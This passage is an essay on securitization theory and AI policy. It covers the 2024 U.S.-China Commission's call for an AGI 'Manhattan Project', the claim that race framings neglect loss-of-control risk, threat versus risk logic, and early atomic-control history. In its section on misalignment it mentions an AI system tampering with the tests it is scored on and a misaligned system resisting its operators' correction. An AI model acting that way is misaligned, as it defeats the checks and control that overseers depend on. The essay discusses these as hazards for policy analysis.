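# Securitization and the neglect of self-inflicted risk in emergency framings

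## What securitization means and what is said to be neglected

Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept that an issue threatens survival and therefore requires measures outside normal politics. Scholars of international relations developed the concept in the 1990s and have since applied it to issues including immigration, HIV/AIDS, terrorism and minority rights. It also underlies a narrower claim, the neglect claim, that casting a rival as an existential threat makes officials omit, discount or fail to act on the dangers of their own state's response. In artificial intelligence (AI), that response is a crash programme to build systems more capable than the rival's, and its main internal danger is that the builders lose control of those systems.

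### The 2024 call for an AI "Manhattan Project"

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the United States Congress, released its annual report. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, counted 32 recommendations and identified one as the Commission's top request. That recommendation, in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which the commissioners meant systems that equal or beat people in every cognitive domain. The original Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War.

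The text then describes two specific actions. Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest in an existing system that puts urgent defence orders ahead of others.

The recommendation and its two sub-items do not address the programme's own dangers. They contain no safety requirement, no provision for a system its builders cannot control, and no condition under which work would stop.

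The chapter's section on AI mentions safety only while discussing other subjects. In a passage on whether companies should release their models openly, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission records the argument that closed models protect better against abuse. Another passage notes that Beijing attended the British AI Safety Summit in 2023 and sent officials to Geneva in May 2024 for talks with American counterparts. The commissioners considered this engagement superficial because China would make no firm commitments on military AI. They came closest to discussing self-inflicted risk when they wrote that the Chinese military's AI systems lack data from real wars and could give officers false assessments or bad recommendations. They presented this as a problem for China and did not ask whether an American system built quickly to compete with China might also have faults.

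Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) read the same recommendation very differently in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They quote it as a sign that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States. They identify three dangers in such a race: the rival may win it, it may set off a war, and humanity may lose control of AI altogether. They write that any analysis ignoring the last danger "is drastically incomplete".

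The Commission's recommendation is incomplete by that standard, but this does not show that fear of China caused the omission. The letter that opens the Commission's *2024 Executive Summary* describes the commissioners' mandate as reporting on the national security implications of trade and economic relations with China. People with that job will write mostly about China whether or not there is an emergency. A recommendation a few lines long is also unlikely to contain a safety plan.

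### How an issue becomes a security issue

The basic model of securitization comes from a group of scholars known as the Copenhagen School. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, traces it from a 1995 chapter by Ole Wæver to its fullest statement, the 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Wæver borrowed the idea of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speech act is an utterance that performs an action instead of describing one, as saying "I promise" makes a promise. In Wæver's account, a state representative who utters "security" moves a matter into a special category and claims the right to use whatever means will block the danger.

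Step by step, with the 2024 recommendation as the worked case:

1. A securitizing actor speaks, usually a political leader or someone else whose office lends weight to the words. Here it is the Commission.
2. The actor names a referent object, meaning the thing that needs protection. Most often this is a state, though it can be humanity as a whole, in which case scholars speak of macrosecuritization. The Commission's referent object is the United States, and more exactly its economic and military lead.
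3. The actor declares that something threatens the survival of that object. The Commission points to China's rapid technological progress.
4. An audience accepts the declaration or does not. The Commission's audience is Congress.
5. Acceptance opens the way to extraordinary measures, which normal politics would have delayed or refused. The Commission wants a national crash programme with special contracting powers and priority over other orders.

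The recommendation fits the theory only loosely at the third step. The Commission warned that Chinese progress "threatens U.S. economic and military leadership" and could tip the global balance of power, but a country can survive losing that leadership. Most of the emergency in the text comes from the comparison with a wartime weapons project, so on a strict reading of the theory the recommendation is a borderline case of securitization.

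As McDonald reports, Wæver later listed conditions that help a declaration succeed. They concern the form of the statement, the position of the speaker, and the history that an audience already associates with the threat. The "Manhattan Project" comparison illustrates the last of these, because the name evokes a good deal of history in Washington. There are comparable examples in China. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Chinese commentators called the 2017 defeat of their country's top Go player by Google's AlphaGo program a "Sputnik moment", and two months later the State Council issued a plan to make China a leader in AI by 2030. In 2023 the State Council cited foreign "containment" as a reason to speed up technological self-reliance. The model can describe either side of a rivalry, and the neglect claim applies to Beijing as much as to Washington.

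### Attempts, successes and the truth of the threat

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the declaration by itself a securitizing move. It becomes a securitization when the audience consents. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. McDonald gives the example of Tony Blair, the British prime minister who presented Saddam Hussein's weapons programme to the public as an imminent threat before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Depending on how one reads the Copenhagen authors, the securitization happened in Blair's statements, in Parliament's vote to deploy troops, or in the invasion itself.

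On its own, the 2024 recommendation is only an attempt at securitization. The Commission can advise Congress but cannot commit it to anything, so acceptance would require a statute, an appropriation or a DX rating issued by the secretary of defense. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the Commission's next annual report urged Congress to begin a sweeping effort to keep the United States ahead of China in quantum technology and AI. In March 2026 a Commission working paper, *Two Loops* (2026), repeated the 2024 definition of AGI. The idea is still circulating at the Commission, but that is far from acceptance by Congress or the secretary of defense.

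Securitization theory is designed to explain how an issue comes to be treated as a security threat, not whether the threat is real. That status depends on speakers and audiences, and an audience may accept a false alarm or reject an accurate warning. Calling the Commission's recommendation a securitizing move therefore does not imply that it is inaccurate. The facts about China have to be checked separately, and in 2024 they were mixed. The Commission reported that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, while China was having "mixed success". Some readers will see this as a reason for calm, others as a lead worth large sacrifices to defend. Writing two years later, Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If they are wrong, the case for haste is stronger, but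 the description of how Washington talks about China does not change.

Users of the theory sometimes take the claim that officials have securitized an issue to mean that they are exaggerating the threat, but exaggeration has to be shown with separate evidence. This is an easy mistake to make because Wæver himself regarded securitization as a failure of normal politics and generally preferred to take issues off the security agenda, a step he named desecuritization. McDonald notes that the later work played this preference down without giving it up.

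### What critics say the model leaves out

One complaint is that the model relies too much on speech. Images also shape ideas of danger, and McDonald cites Michael Williams's argument that television pictures of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 were central to how Americans understood the threat. Broadcasters who show such pictures may not have an emergency measure in mind or the power to carry one out, so they fit badly into a model of leaders who speak with a purpose.

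Another weakness of the theory is its vagueness about the audience's role. Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005, according to McDonald, that this vagueness comes from the theory's borrowing from Austin. It is unclear whether an utterance securitizes an issue by itself, which would make the audience unnecessary, or is only a proposal that the audience must accept. McDonald adds that the Copenhagen School never properly explains what an audience's backing consists of or how an observer would recognise it. For an American AI programme, the audience might be Congress, the Pentagon, a few company executives or the voters, and these could easily accept different parts of the message.

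Didier Bigo and the Paris School object that much securitization involves no dramatic declaration. Officials whom Bigo calls "professional managers of unease" build up a threat through surveillance, border checks and the allocation of cases to the police. McDonald illustrates the point with Australia. In August 2001 the government sent the navy to stop the *Tampa*, a cargo ship that had rescued more than 400 asylum-seekers, and its leaders described asylum-seekers as an immediate threat to security. The detention centres already existed and the hostile rhetoric went back to the mid-1990s, so what looks like a textbook securitization over a few weeks had been building for years.

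The objection matters for AI because a DX rating is a routine instrument of this kind. An agency could put AI on a priority list, classify AI research and tighten export rules on AI without anyone giving a speech about national survival. A study based only on speeches would miss these measures. It would also miss safety work done in an ordinary office without publicity, and would then wrongly report that safety had been neglected.

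Lene Hansen's criticism comes closest to the subject of neglect. Writing about women's insecurity, she argues that a theory about authoritative speech has little to offer on people who cannot speak with authority, and ends up adding to their silence. An engineer in a crash programme who doubts that the system is safe may be in a similar position, since he or she holds no office from which to declare a threat.

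### Self-inflicted risk, misalignment and loss of control

Self-inflicted risk is the chance that a state's own programme will harm that state, or everyone, without any hostile act. For example, a laboratory studying a pathogen to prepare for germ warfare might leak it.

The phrase "without any hostile act" separates accidents from misuse and attack. An accident is harm nobody intended. Misuse is deliberate harm by someone who has access to the technology, such as a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a biological weapon. An attack is an adversary's act against the state or its systems. In its pages on the Chinese military, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes both an accident, in which a system without combat data may mislead its own commanders, and an attack, in which an enemy may "poison" the data the system depends on.

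Some harms that trace back to a government's own programme fall outside the definition because they also require a hostile act. This is the case if a rival steals and uses a dangerous model the government built, or strikes first because it fears losing the race. Of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues list, only the loss of control requires no decision by an adversary. Self-inflicted risk is therefore a narrower category than "everything that could go wrong because of the race", and a government might take the risk of war very seriously while overlooking self-inflicted risk.

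An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a modern system rather than writing its aims line by line. They adjust it over many rounds until its behaviour scores well, and it may score well for reasons they did not foresee. For example, a system trained to write software that passes a set of tests may learn to tamper with the tests.

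Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment need not lead to it, because operators who notice that a system is misaligned can switch it off and retrain it. Loss of control can also happen without misalignment, if an institution hands over so many decisions, at such speed, that nobody can practically take them back. The worst case is a system that pursues the wrong aims and is capable enough to prevent correction. The harm still counts as self-inflicted because no government or person chose to attack, even though a machine resisting its operators may look like an enemy.

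Rendall and colleagues argue that a race could make this more likely in two ways. Competitors may cut back on safety practices and resist regulation to keep up. AI systems that help design their successors could also set off an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities grow faster than states and societies can adapt. They acknowledge that this idea has serious critics. Some reject the idea of an explosion altogether, and others point out that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement and production before they change much. Any fair test of whether officials neglect the hazard must therefore allow for the dispute over its size.

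### Three strengths of the neglect claim

The neglect claim is that casting a rival as an existential threat *causes* officials to neglect self-inflicted risk. A document that overlooks the risk is evidence of neglect, but not of its cause. Its authors may have had a narrow mandate, as the Commission did, or no technical staff, or sincere doubts that loss of control is possible. Better evidence would come from comparing the same office before and after it adopted the language of a race, or two offices with similar duties of which only one used that language. Equal neglect in either comparison would count against the claim. It would also count against the claim if officials began to study loss of control *because* someone had told them that AI is a security matter. This is entirely possible, since security agencies have long experience guarding dangerous technology.

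What "neglect" means can also vary, and three versions of the claim need different evidence.

The first version of the charge is omission, meaning that officials do not name the hazard. This version is the easiest to check and refute, because one clear passage about losing control of the state's own systems refutes it for that document. Warnings about Chinese models or terrorists with chatbots would not count, because they concern somebody else's conduct. The text of the 2024 recommendation fits the charge, but it is one text from one advisory body, and officials may discuss the hazard in classified papers.

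Discounting, in which officials name the hazard but give it less weight than the evidence supports, is harder to establish. A low estimate is not proof by itself, because the hazard may be small, and an official who had read the critics of the intelligence explosion could honestly reach a low figure. Officials would reveal discounting if they assumed the worst about the rival's programme but demanded proof before worrying about their own. An assessment that applied the same tests and the same tolerance for uncertainty to both dangers would count against discounting, even if it ranked the rival as the greater danger. The Commission's recommendation cannot be checked this way because it contains no estimate of the hazard.

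The last version is inaction. Officials name the hazard, perhaps even rate it as grave, but no office is responsible for it, no budget pays for work on it, and no stopping rule fixes in advance the conditions under which the programme halts. Evidence of action is found in organisation charts, appropriations and contract terms more than in strategy papers. The most convincing evidence would be a record that the responsible office once delayed or changed the programme and the leadership accepted the loss of time. A rule that nobody has yet had cause to use is weaker evidence. The two actions that the Commission proposed in 2024 would have supplied contracting authority, money and priority, but no such office or rule. Congress could have added both while drafting the law.

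## Why a danger without an enemy is hard to present as a security threat

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission easily named China as a rival in 2024 because China is a state with an army and published plans. A faulty American AI system is much harder to present as a threat. Olaf Corry, a scholar of international relations, explained much of this difficulty in work on climate change, another danger that no government set out to cause.

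### Direct causes of harm and the conditions that allow it

Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, separates direct causes of harm from the conditions that make harm possible (constitutive causes). An army crossing a border is a direct cause. When a river floods a town, the conditions include houses on low ground, neglected embankments and a warming climate, none of which is an attacker. Threat logic deals with direct causes, while risk logic deals with the conditions. Corry calls risk logic "second-order" security politics because it acts one step before the harm. He calls turning an issue into a matter of risk "riskification", and treats it as separate from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers.

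The table below compares the two logics with ordinary politics. It follows a scheme that *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) adapted from earlier work by Mark Rhinard and colleagues. Some details come from *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance* (Morsut and Engen, 2023).

| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
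| What it describes | Direct harm to something valued, from a definite source and within a definite time | Conditions that could lead to harm, from several sources and at an uncertain date | A problem that people can measure and adjust |
| What it demands | Defence against the source of the danger | Better management and more resilience in the thing at risk | The best balance between this and other goods |
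| What it permits | Exceptional measures, such as secrecy and action without the usual constraints | Precautions, including safety margins | Compromise |

Securitization and riskification also direct measures at different targets. Corry, quoted by Morsut and Engen, says that securitization aims exceptional measures at "external and ungovernable threatening others". A state cannot govern an enemy, so it deters or fights one. Riskification leads to lasting changes in the protected object itself that make it less vulnerable and easier to govern, as when a town rebuilds its embankments.

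### A rival's programme and a misaligned system at home

A rival's AI programme fits threat logic easily, because a foreign state might build superior AI and use it to coerce or attack others. Defence would mean getting there first and keeping advanced chips out of the rival's hands, and the emergency would permit secrecy, fast contracts and priority over other orders. An analyst using risk logic would instead ask what makes a rival's lead dangerous, and might point to reliance on a few chip factories, poorly guarded laboratories or the lack of a dependable channel for talks in a crisis. Spare suppliers, tighter laboratory security and a hotline would be useful whatever the rival intends.

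Risk logic still works well if a domestic system is misaligned, because each condition for harm suggests a precaution. These conditions include training that rewards good scores however they are achieved, test periods too short to expose faults, broad access to other computers, and no one with authority to halt the work.

This danger is hard to present as a security threat, partly because nobody intends the harm, and experiments suggest that people react more strongly to intentional harm. A speaker could portray a system as the enemy if it resisted its operators, but a warning is most useful earlier, while the system is a product that does well on its tests. Officials have no troop movements or hostile speeches to point to.

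The people who build the system are also compatriots, and in a crash programme they are the contractors the government relies on for its defence. A minister who named them as the source of the danger would be accusing his own side, and perhaps himself, so the officials with the standing to declare a threat have the least reason to declare this one.

The remedy for self-inflicted risk is the hardest part to fit into a security framing. A successful securitization frees the protector from ordinary restraints, while self-inflicted risk calls for more of them, such as longer tests, limits on what a system may do, and a rule for stopping. When a rival is close behind and the system may be misaligned, a month's delay helps the rival but may also prevent harm. A threat framing covers only the loss to the rival, so it gives an official no way to weigh that loss against the added safety.

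Officials can present the hazard as a security threat by attaching an enemy to it, for example by warning that foreign spies will steal a powerful model or tamper with its training data. Such warnings can be correct and may win money for security at AI laboratories, but the resulting measures keep outsiders out and do not reveal whether a model has learned the wrong aims. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful about a national security framing. They point out that loss of control would harm individual states as well as humanity, and that governments share an interest in keeping their monopoly on force. A government that treated uncontrollable AI as a threat to itself might then adopt measures that also protected other countries. This could happen only if officials described loss of control as a danger in its own right and not as a form of espionage.

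### Beck on dangers that societies manufacture

In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that modern industry produces its gravest hazards as by-products of its own success. His examples included nuclear power, toxic chemicals and genetic technology. People usually cannot see or smell these hazards, so they depend on experts to detect them, many of whom work for the industries or agencies that created the hazards. Beck also described "organized irresponsibility", in which many firms, ministries and scientists contribute to a danger while following the rules, and nobody is held responsible for the whole.

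A government AI programme is a close parallel. One company may train the model, another may run the data centre and an agency may use the system, while the company that hopes to sell the model holds the best evidence of misalignment. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Beck distinguished terrorism, in which people intend the catastrophe, from ecological and financial dangers, which are side effects of what people do for other reasons.

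Beck's account explains where such dangers come from better than it explains how officials rank them. Many governments license nuclear plants and medicines under strict rules, so a society can manufacture a danger and still attend to it. Those controls mostly came from legislation and regulation, and few required a declaration that the nation's survival was at stake. Beck's account therefore supports the view that manufactured dangers are hard to securitize more than the view that officials neglect them.

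### Emergencies without an enemy

Governments sometimes declare emergencies without an enemy, as many did in 2020 when they closed borders and confined people to their homes because of a virus. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, summarises a theory of when securitization is morally permissible that allows for such cases. She requires a real threat to survival. As the criminologist Ian Loader explains in the same symposium, an agent may intend that threat, an agent may cause it, or there may be no agent at all, as with floods and pandemics. A misaligned system would belong with the threats that an agent causes.

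The pandemic is an imperfect guide to AI. Hospitals and daily death counts made the pandemic urgent even without an enemy, and the restrictions fell mainly on the public. A warning about losing control of AI has to persuade people before there are any casualties, and acting on it would require the government to restrain a programme of its own.

*Emergency measures?* (McDonald, 2024) compares how the United States, Britain and Australia responded to terrorism and climate change in the early 2000s. Both dangers were uncertain, and proposals for managing both used the language of risk and precaution. McDonald judges that climate change was clearly the more fundamental threat to life, yet the three governments took exceptional measures only against terrorism. He accepts that terrorism seemed more immediate, that a state could act against it alone, and that leaders saw different costs and benefits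 in acting against each danger. But he gives most weight to the leaders' ideological commitments, which also influenced how they saw those costs and benefits.

If he is right, the absence of an enemy is only part of the explanation. A government that dislikes regulating companies may disregard loss of control whether or not it has a rival, and an observer could mistake that dislike for an effect of securitization. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because terrorism both had an enemy and suited the leaders' beliefs. McDonald also chose three leading participants in the "war on terror", so their conduct is limited evidence about other governments.

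### Two vocabularies in American texts on AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for threat logic and risk logic in 25 texts about AI from technical organisations, individual experts, American government bodies and the press, for which they took CNN and *The New York Times* as representative outlets. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation". The first codes came from securitization theory, and they added others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. They treated urgent calls to action and the language of threats as signs of threat logic, and references to underlying causes, everyday dangers and familiar kinds of regulation as signs of risk logic.

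"Security" was the most frequent code, with 1,367 appearances, followed by "risk" with 1,135. "Militarization" appeared 575 times, "regulation" 457, "threat" 383 and "adversary" 255. The vocabularies of risk and threat are easier to tell apart by which codes appeared together. "Regulation" coincided with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times. "Adversary" coincided with "militarization" 18 times and with "regulation" once.

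The code "militarization" never appeared together with "catastrophic", while "catastrophic" appeared 41 times with "control" and 19 times with "regulation". We would expect discussions of military AI and catastrophe not to overlap if the neglect claim were true, but the gap may also reflect who wrote about which subject. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the recurring use of "catastrophic" in statements by scientists and not in domestic government documents. The counts are also small.

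Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells draw their main contrast between a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised Congress and the president, and President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67% of codings in the report and 1.60% in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34% and 20.32% respectively. The most frequent code in the order was "risk", at 42.24%. In the report, "adversary" made up 5.5% of codings, and they counted 696 references to China. They class the report as threat logic and the order as mainly risk logic.

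The remaining texts complicate this pattern. In a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for legislators, 43.7% of the codings were for "militarization", about four times the commission's share. Two texts fitted neither logic. One was a State Department statement from September 2024, in which the researchers found no threatening enemy, no future risk and nothing in need of protection.

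The technical organisations mostly wrote about humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells assign three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, to risk logic. They assign the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, to threat logic. That one-sentence statement placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It named no enemy, so it is possible to declare a threat without one. It also proposed no specific remedy, so its signatories did not have to say whose programme should slow down.

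### Limits of the comparison

The researchers chose the 25 texts for their subject and their authors' standing, and tried to include conflicting views. But a hand-picked set this small cannot show how often the American government as a whole uses either vocabulary.

Counting codes is also a rough way to detect an argument. A call for autonomous weapons and a warning against them could both raise the count for "militarization". The Congressional Research Service's figure is an example, since a briefing on the military uses of AI will score highly even if its tone is calm. "Control" could refer to export controls, arms control or human control over a machine, and only the last concerns loss of control.

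Different mandates may also explain the contrast. Congress set up the commission to consider national security and defence, while much of the executive order gave instructions to civilian agencies, and an order that creates rules will naturally contain a lot about regulation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge that mandates and institutional structure may account for the difference. They also note that most of the texts with a threat logic date from Donald Trump's first administration and most of those with a risk logic from Biden's. They call this evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's 2020 order on the use of AI in federal agencies leaned towards the language of risk. The dates also matter because the commission's text, as they cite it, is an interim report from November 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT changed what most officials thought AI could do.

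The study's codes are its largest weakness as evidence for the neglect claim. No code for which the article reports figures is specific to the risk that a government's own system escapes its operators' control. The executive order could score highly on "risk" and "regulation" because of worries about terrorists and hackers. In the passage that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells quote, the order lists biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers". The study is good evidence that American texts on AI use two different vocabularies, but it does not show that the vocabulary of threat displaces attention to self-inflicted risk.

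### Treating AI through risk management

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend that governments move from threat logic to risk logic and, over the long term, from risk logic to ordinary politics. Their example is a rule in the 2023 order that required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and their test results. Regulators of medicines and aircraft impose similar duties without declaring an emergency. Both researchers work for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study, so their preference for managing risks is not surprising. It is still sensible for self-inflicted risk, because a risk manager's ordinary work is to look for faults in the organisation's own conduct.

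One objection to risk language is that it lacks urgency. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) notes that a threat is direct and "looming", while a risk can be uncertain and distant. A danger without a date easily loses money and attention to one that seems imminent, as climate change did in the three countries McDonald examined. Regulators can act quickly on a risk once they have evidence. In March 2019 aviation authorities around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second fatal crash, although no enemy was involved. But by then 346 people had died in the two crashes. For a system that might resist correction, a regulator would need to set the triggers for action in advance and base them on warning signs rather than casualties. Treating the danger as a risk allows for such triggers but does not ensure that regulators set them.

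The opposite worry is that risk language may justify too much because, unlike a war, which can end, a risk can always be reduced further. Corry's article responds to writers who say that the politics of risk makes exceptional measures permanent and extends them to hypothetical dangers. Hobson and Corry see this tendency in the "vulnerable world hypothesis" of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2019 that some future technology might let small groups destroy civilisation. They think the argument leads towards global surveillance and pre-emptive policing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells concede a milder form of the objection, that constant talk of risk can make insecurity seem normal.

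Threat logic can also lead to permanent measures. In the symposium that Floyd introduces, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras describes a resolution that the United Nations Security Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of September 2001. It obliged every member state to change its criminal law on terrorist financing and had no end date. The bodies that formed around it have time-limited mandates, which the UN always renews. A fear of lasting measures is therefore a good reason to ask whom they bind, but a poor reason to prefer threat logic. Permanent inspection of the few companies that train the most capable models would resemble aviation safety, whereas permanent monitoring of everyone who owns a computer is what Hobson and Corry fear.

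The two logics may also be impossible to keep apart in practice. Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, examined 388 United Nations and European Union documents from 1972 to 2023. They found that the UN at first treated climate change through long-term risk management and influenced the EU's adaptation policies. The EU then intermittently brought threat language back into the UN. Security agencies have used the vocabulary of risk for years, and *National security risks?* examines the British government's 2010 National Security Strategy as an example. The same overlap appears in the American study, where "security" coincided with "risk" 145 times and with "threat" 90 times, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list "risk" among the typical codes of both patterns.

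The mixing weakens any test that relies on words, but Morsut and Rhinard also look at who gains authority and which instruments they receive. Giving technical experts assessment methods and monitoring duties suggests risk logic, while giving higher authorities military resources suggests threat logic. By that standard, an AI strategy could mention risk on every page and still follow threat logic if it funded faster development and assigned nobody to test the result.

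### Desecuritization

Wæver generally preferred desecuritization, the return of an issue from the security agenda to ordinary politics. McDonald explains that this is because ordinary politics leaves room for debate and deliberation, whereas security politics invites secrecy, emergency powers and illiberal practices. The working paper *What's at Stake in Securitising Climate Change?* (2013) records a further objection from critics of "climate security", that the link with security may legitimise larger military budgets without tackling the causes of climate change. The same could happen with AI if a defence ministry received funds to prevent loss of control and spent them on more capable systems.

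Ordinary politics is attractive for dealing with self-inflicted risk because it gives doubters somewhere to speak. Paul Roe, another contributor to the symposium, has described securitized decisions as marked by "silence and speed". An engineer who suspects that a model is misaligned has a better chance of being heard by a legislative committee with time to take evidence than in a classified programme with a deadline. But Roe warns that legislatures that deliberate slowly can also approve harmful policies.

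Ordinary politics can also neglect the hazard. Governments trade safety against growth, jobs and convenience, and companies that profit from rapid development lobby in those negotiations. A government that stops describing China as a mortal threat may stop discussing danger altogether. In the American study, the researchers judged that the State Department's statement of September 2024 fitted ordinary politics, and they found no mention of future risks in it.

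Desecuritization also needs a reason that believers in the threat can accept. Floyd holds that a government must end a justified securitization once it has neutralised the threat, and an unjustified one immediately. Officials who think the rival's programme is a real and continuing danger will say that neither condition applies, and they may be right. They could still let a civilian regulator handle the safety of domestic systems in public hearings while intelligence agencies kept watching the rival. The government would have to decide in advance whether the regulator could delay a system that the defence ministry wanted.

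## Protecting the nation and protecting humanity as competing aims

A defence ministry that wants an AI system quickly and a regulator that wants to delay it can both claim to act for security. The ministry is protecting its country from a rival, while the regulator is protecting everyone who would suffer if the system escaped control, including the rival's citizens. In securitization theory, the two offices have different referent objects, meaning the things they aim to protect. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also found this tension between protecting the nation and protecting humanity in their American texts.

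### Security above the level of the state

The Copenhagen School at first concentrated on what it calls the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups treat one another as friends or enemies. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) repeat two reasons for expecting most securitization to happen at this level. States can easily portray each other as threats, and speakers who want to protect individuals or the whole international system struggle to find an audience. Buzan and Wæver then turn to macrosecuritization, which takes place above the middle level.

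Vuori (2024), in *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, lists their four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the "global war on terror". Such large causes link smaller conflicts and often outrank them. During the Cold War, for example, governments treated local disputes in Asia as part of the struggle between communism and capitalism. Each cause also rests on a claim to universal importance, and Buzan and Wæver distinguish four kinds:

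- an ideology that offers the best way of life to everyone, such as Marxism or Christianity
- a doctrine that gives one group superior rights over the rest, such as Nazism
- the defence of existing international institutions, such as state sovereignty
- the defence of humanity or the planet against physical destruction, as in warnings about nuclear war

Macrosecuritization can make a rivalry worse. Both sides in the Cold War believed they were defending a way of life for all humankind, and built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons to do it.

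Unlike a state, humanity has no neighbour to fear. The law also makes it easier to act on a national emergency than on a global one. Vuori points out that most legal systems provide for a national emergency, which gives officials extra powers. A declaration of a global climate emergency mostly acknowledges a danger and gives nobody new powers. A government can often meet a national threat alone or with allies, but a global danger requires cooperation between governments that may distrust each other, and some proposed remedies would require them to surrender sovereignty.

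Warnings on humanity's behalf may even work less well than narrower ones. Vuori compares the Doomsday Clock, which atomic scientists use to show how close they think the world is to catastrophe, with a later humanitarian campaign that described what nuclear weapons do to people's bodies and to hospitals. He judges the later campaign more effective because it led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. However, no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

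### Sears's explanation of why states fail

Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, used macrosecuritization to study dangers that could destroy civilisation or the human species. He defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), and died in a fire in Montreal five months later, before he could turn it into a book. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reproduces the dissertation's abstract.

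Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard presents a danger as a threat to humanity's survival and proposes extraordinary action to avert it, but states respond too weakly to reduce or neutralise the danger.

Sears starts from the fact that no world government can declare a threat on humanity's behalf, so the great powers decide together whether to treat a danger as a threat to humanity. Two accounts of the danger compete for their leaders' attention. In humanity securitization, everyone is at risk from the technology or the environmental change itself. In national securitization, the country is at risk from another country. Sears names three conditions that influence which account prevails: the stability of the distribution of power between states, the strength and aims of the domestic groups promoting each account, and political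 leaders' beliefs about threats. Humanity securitization fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

He surveyed ten cases and counted four as at least partial successes. The table's last column gives an explanation for each outcome that does not depend on great-power rivalry. A test of his theory would have to rule out these explanations.

| Case | Outcome for Sears | Another possible explanation |
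|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | Neither side could safely give up its advantage first |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Partial success | The main treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep theirs |
| Biological weapons | Partial success | Many officers doubted that the weapons were useful |
| Ozone hole | Partial success | Few firms made the harmful chemicals, and they could develop substitutes |
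| Nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking sunlight) | Partial success | A new Soviet leadership also wanted arms cuts to save money |
| Global warming | Failure | Cutting emissions affects the whole economy |
| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | Failure | The weapons had become part of how these states saw themselves |
| Artificial intelligence | Failure so far | Experts disagree about the danger |
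| Climate emergency | Failure | Cutting emissions affects the whole economy |
| Biodiversity loss | Failure | The causes include farming and land use almost everywhere |

### The 1946 proposals for international control of atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and limiting atomic energy to peaceful uses. The United States then had about nine bombs, and no other country had any.

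Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, led a committee to prepare a plan. Its technical advisers included Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, and David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired them. Their report, published in March, reasoned as follows:

1. The same uranium and many of the same plants serve both peaceful and military purposes. A state that merely promises not to build bombs can therefore break its promise quickly.
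2. Inspection would not make such promises credible. Inspectors would be policing national programmes whose managers still had reason to compete with rivals and hide their work.
3. An international authority should therefore control the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself, leaving only safer work to national governments.
4. The authority should spread its plants among several countries. A state that seized the plants on its territory would immediately alarm the others, and they would have plants of their own.

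President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan. On 14 June Baruch opened with an appeal on humanity's behalf, telling the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". But he had added demands of his own to the plan. Violators would face certain punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working.

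Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban the weapons and destroy all stocks within three months, then arrange for control, and the veto would remain.

Each plan left one side exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own weapons work while the Americans still had bombs. Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan on 30 December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

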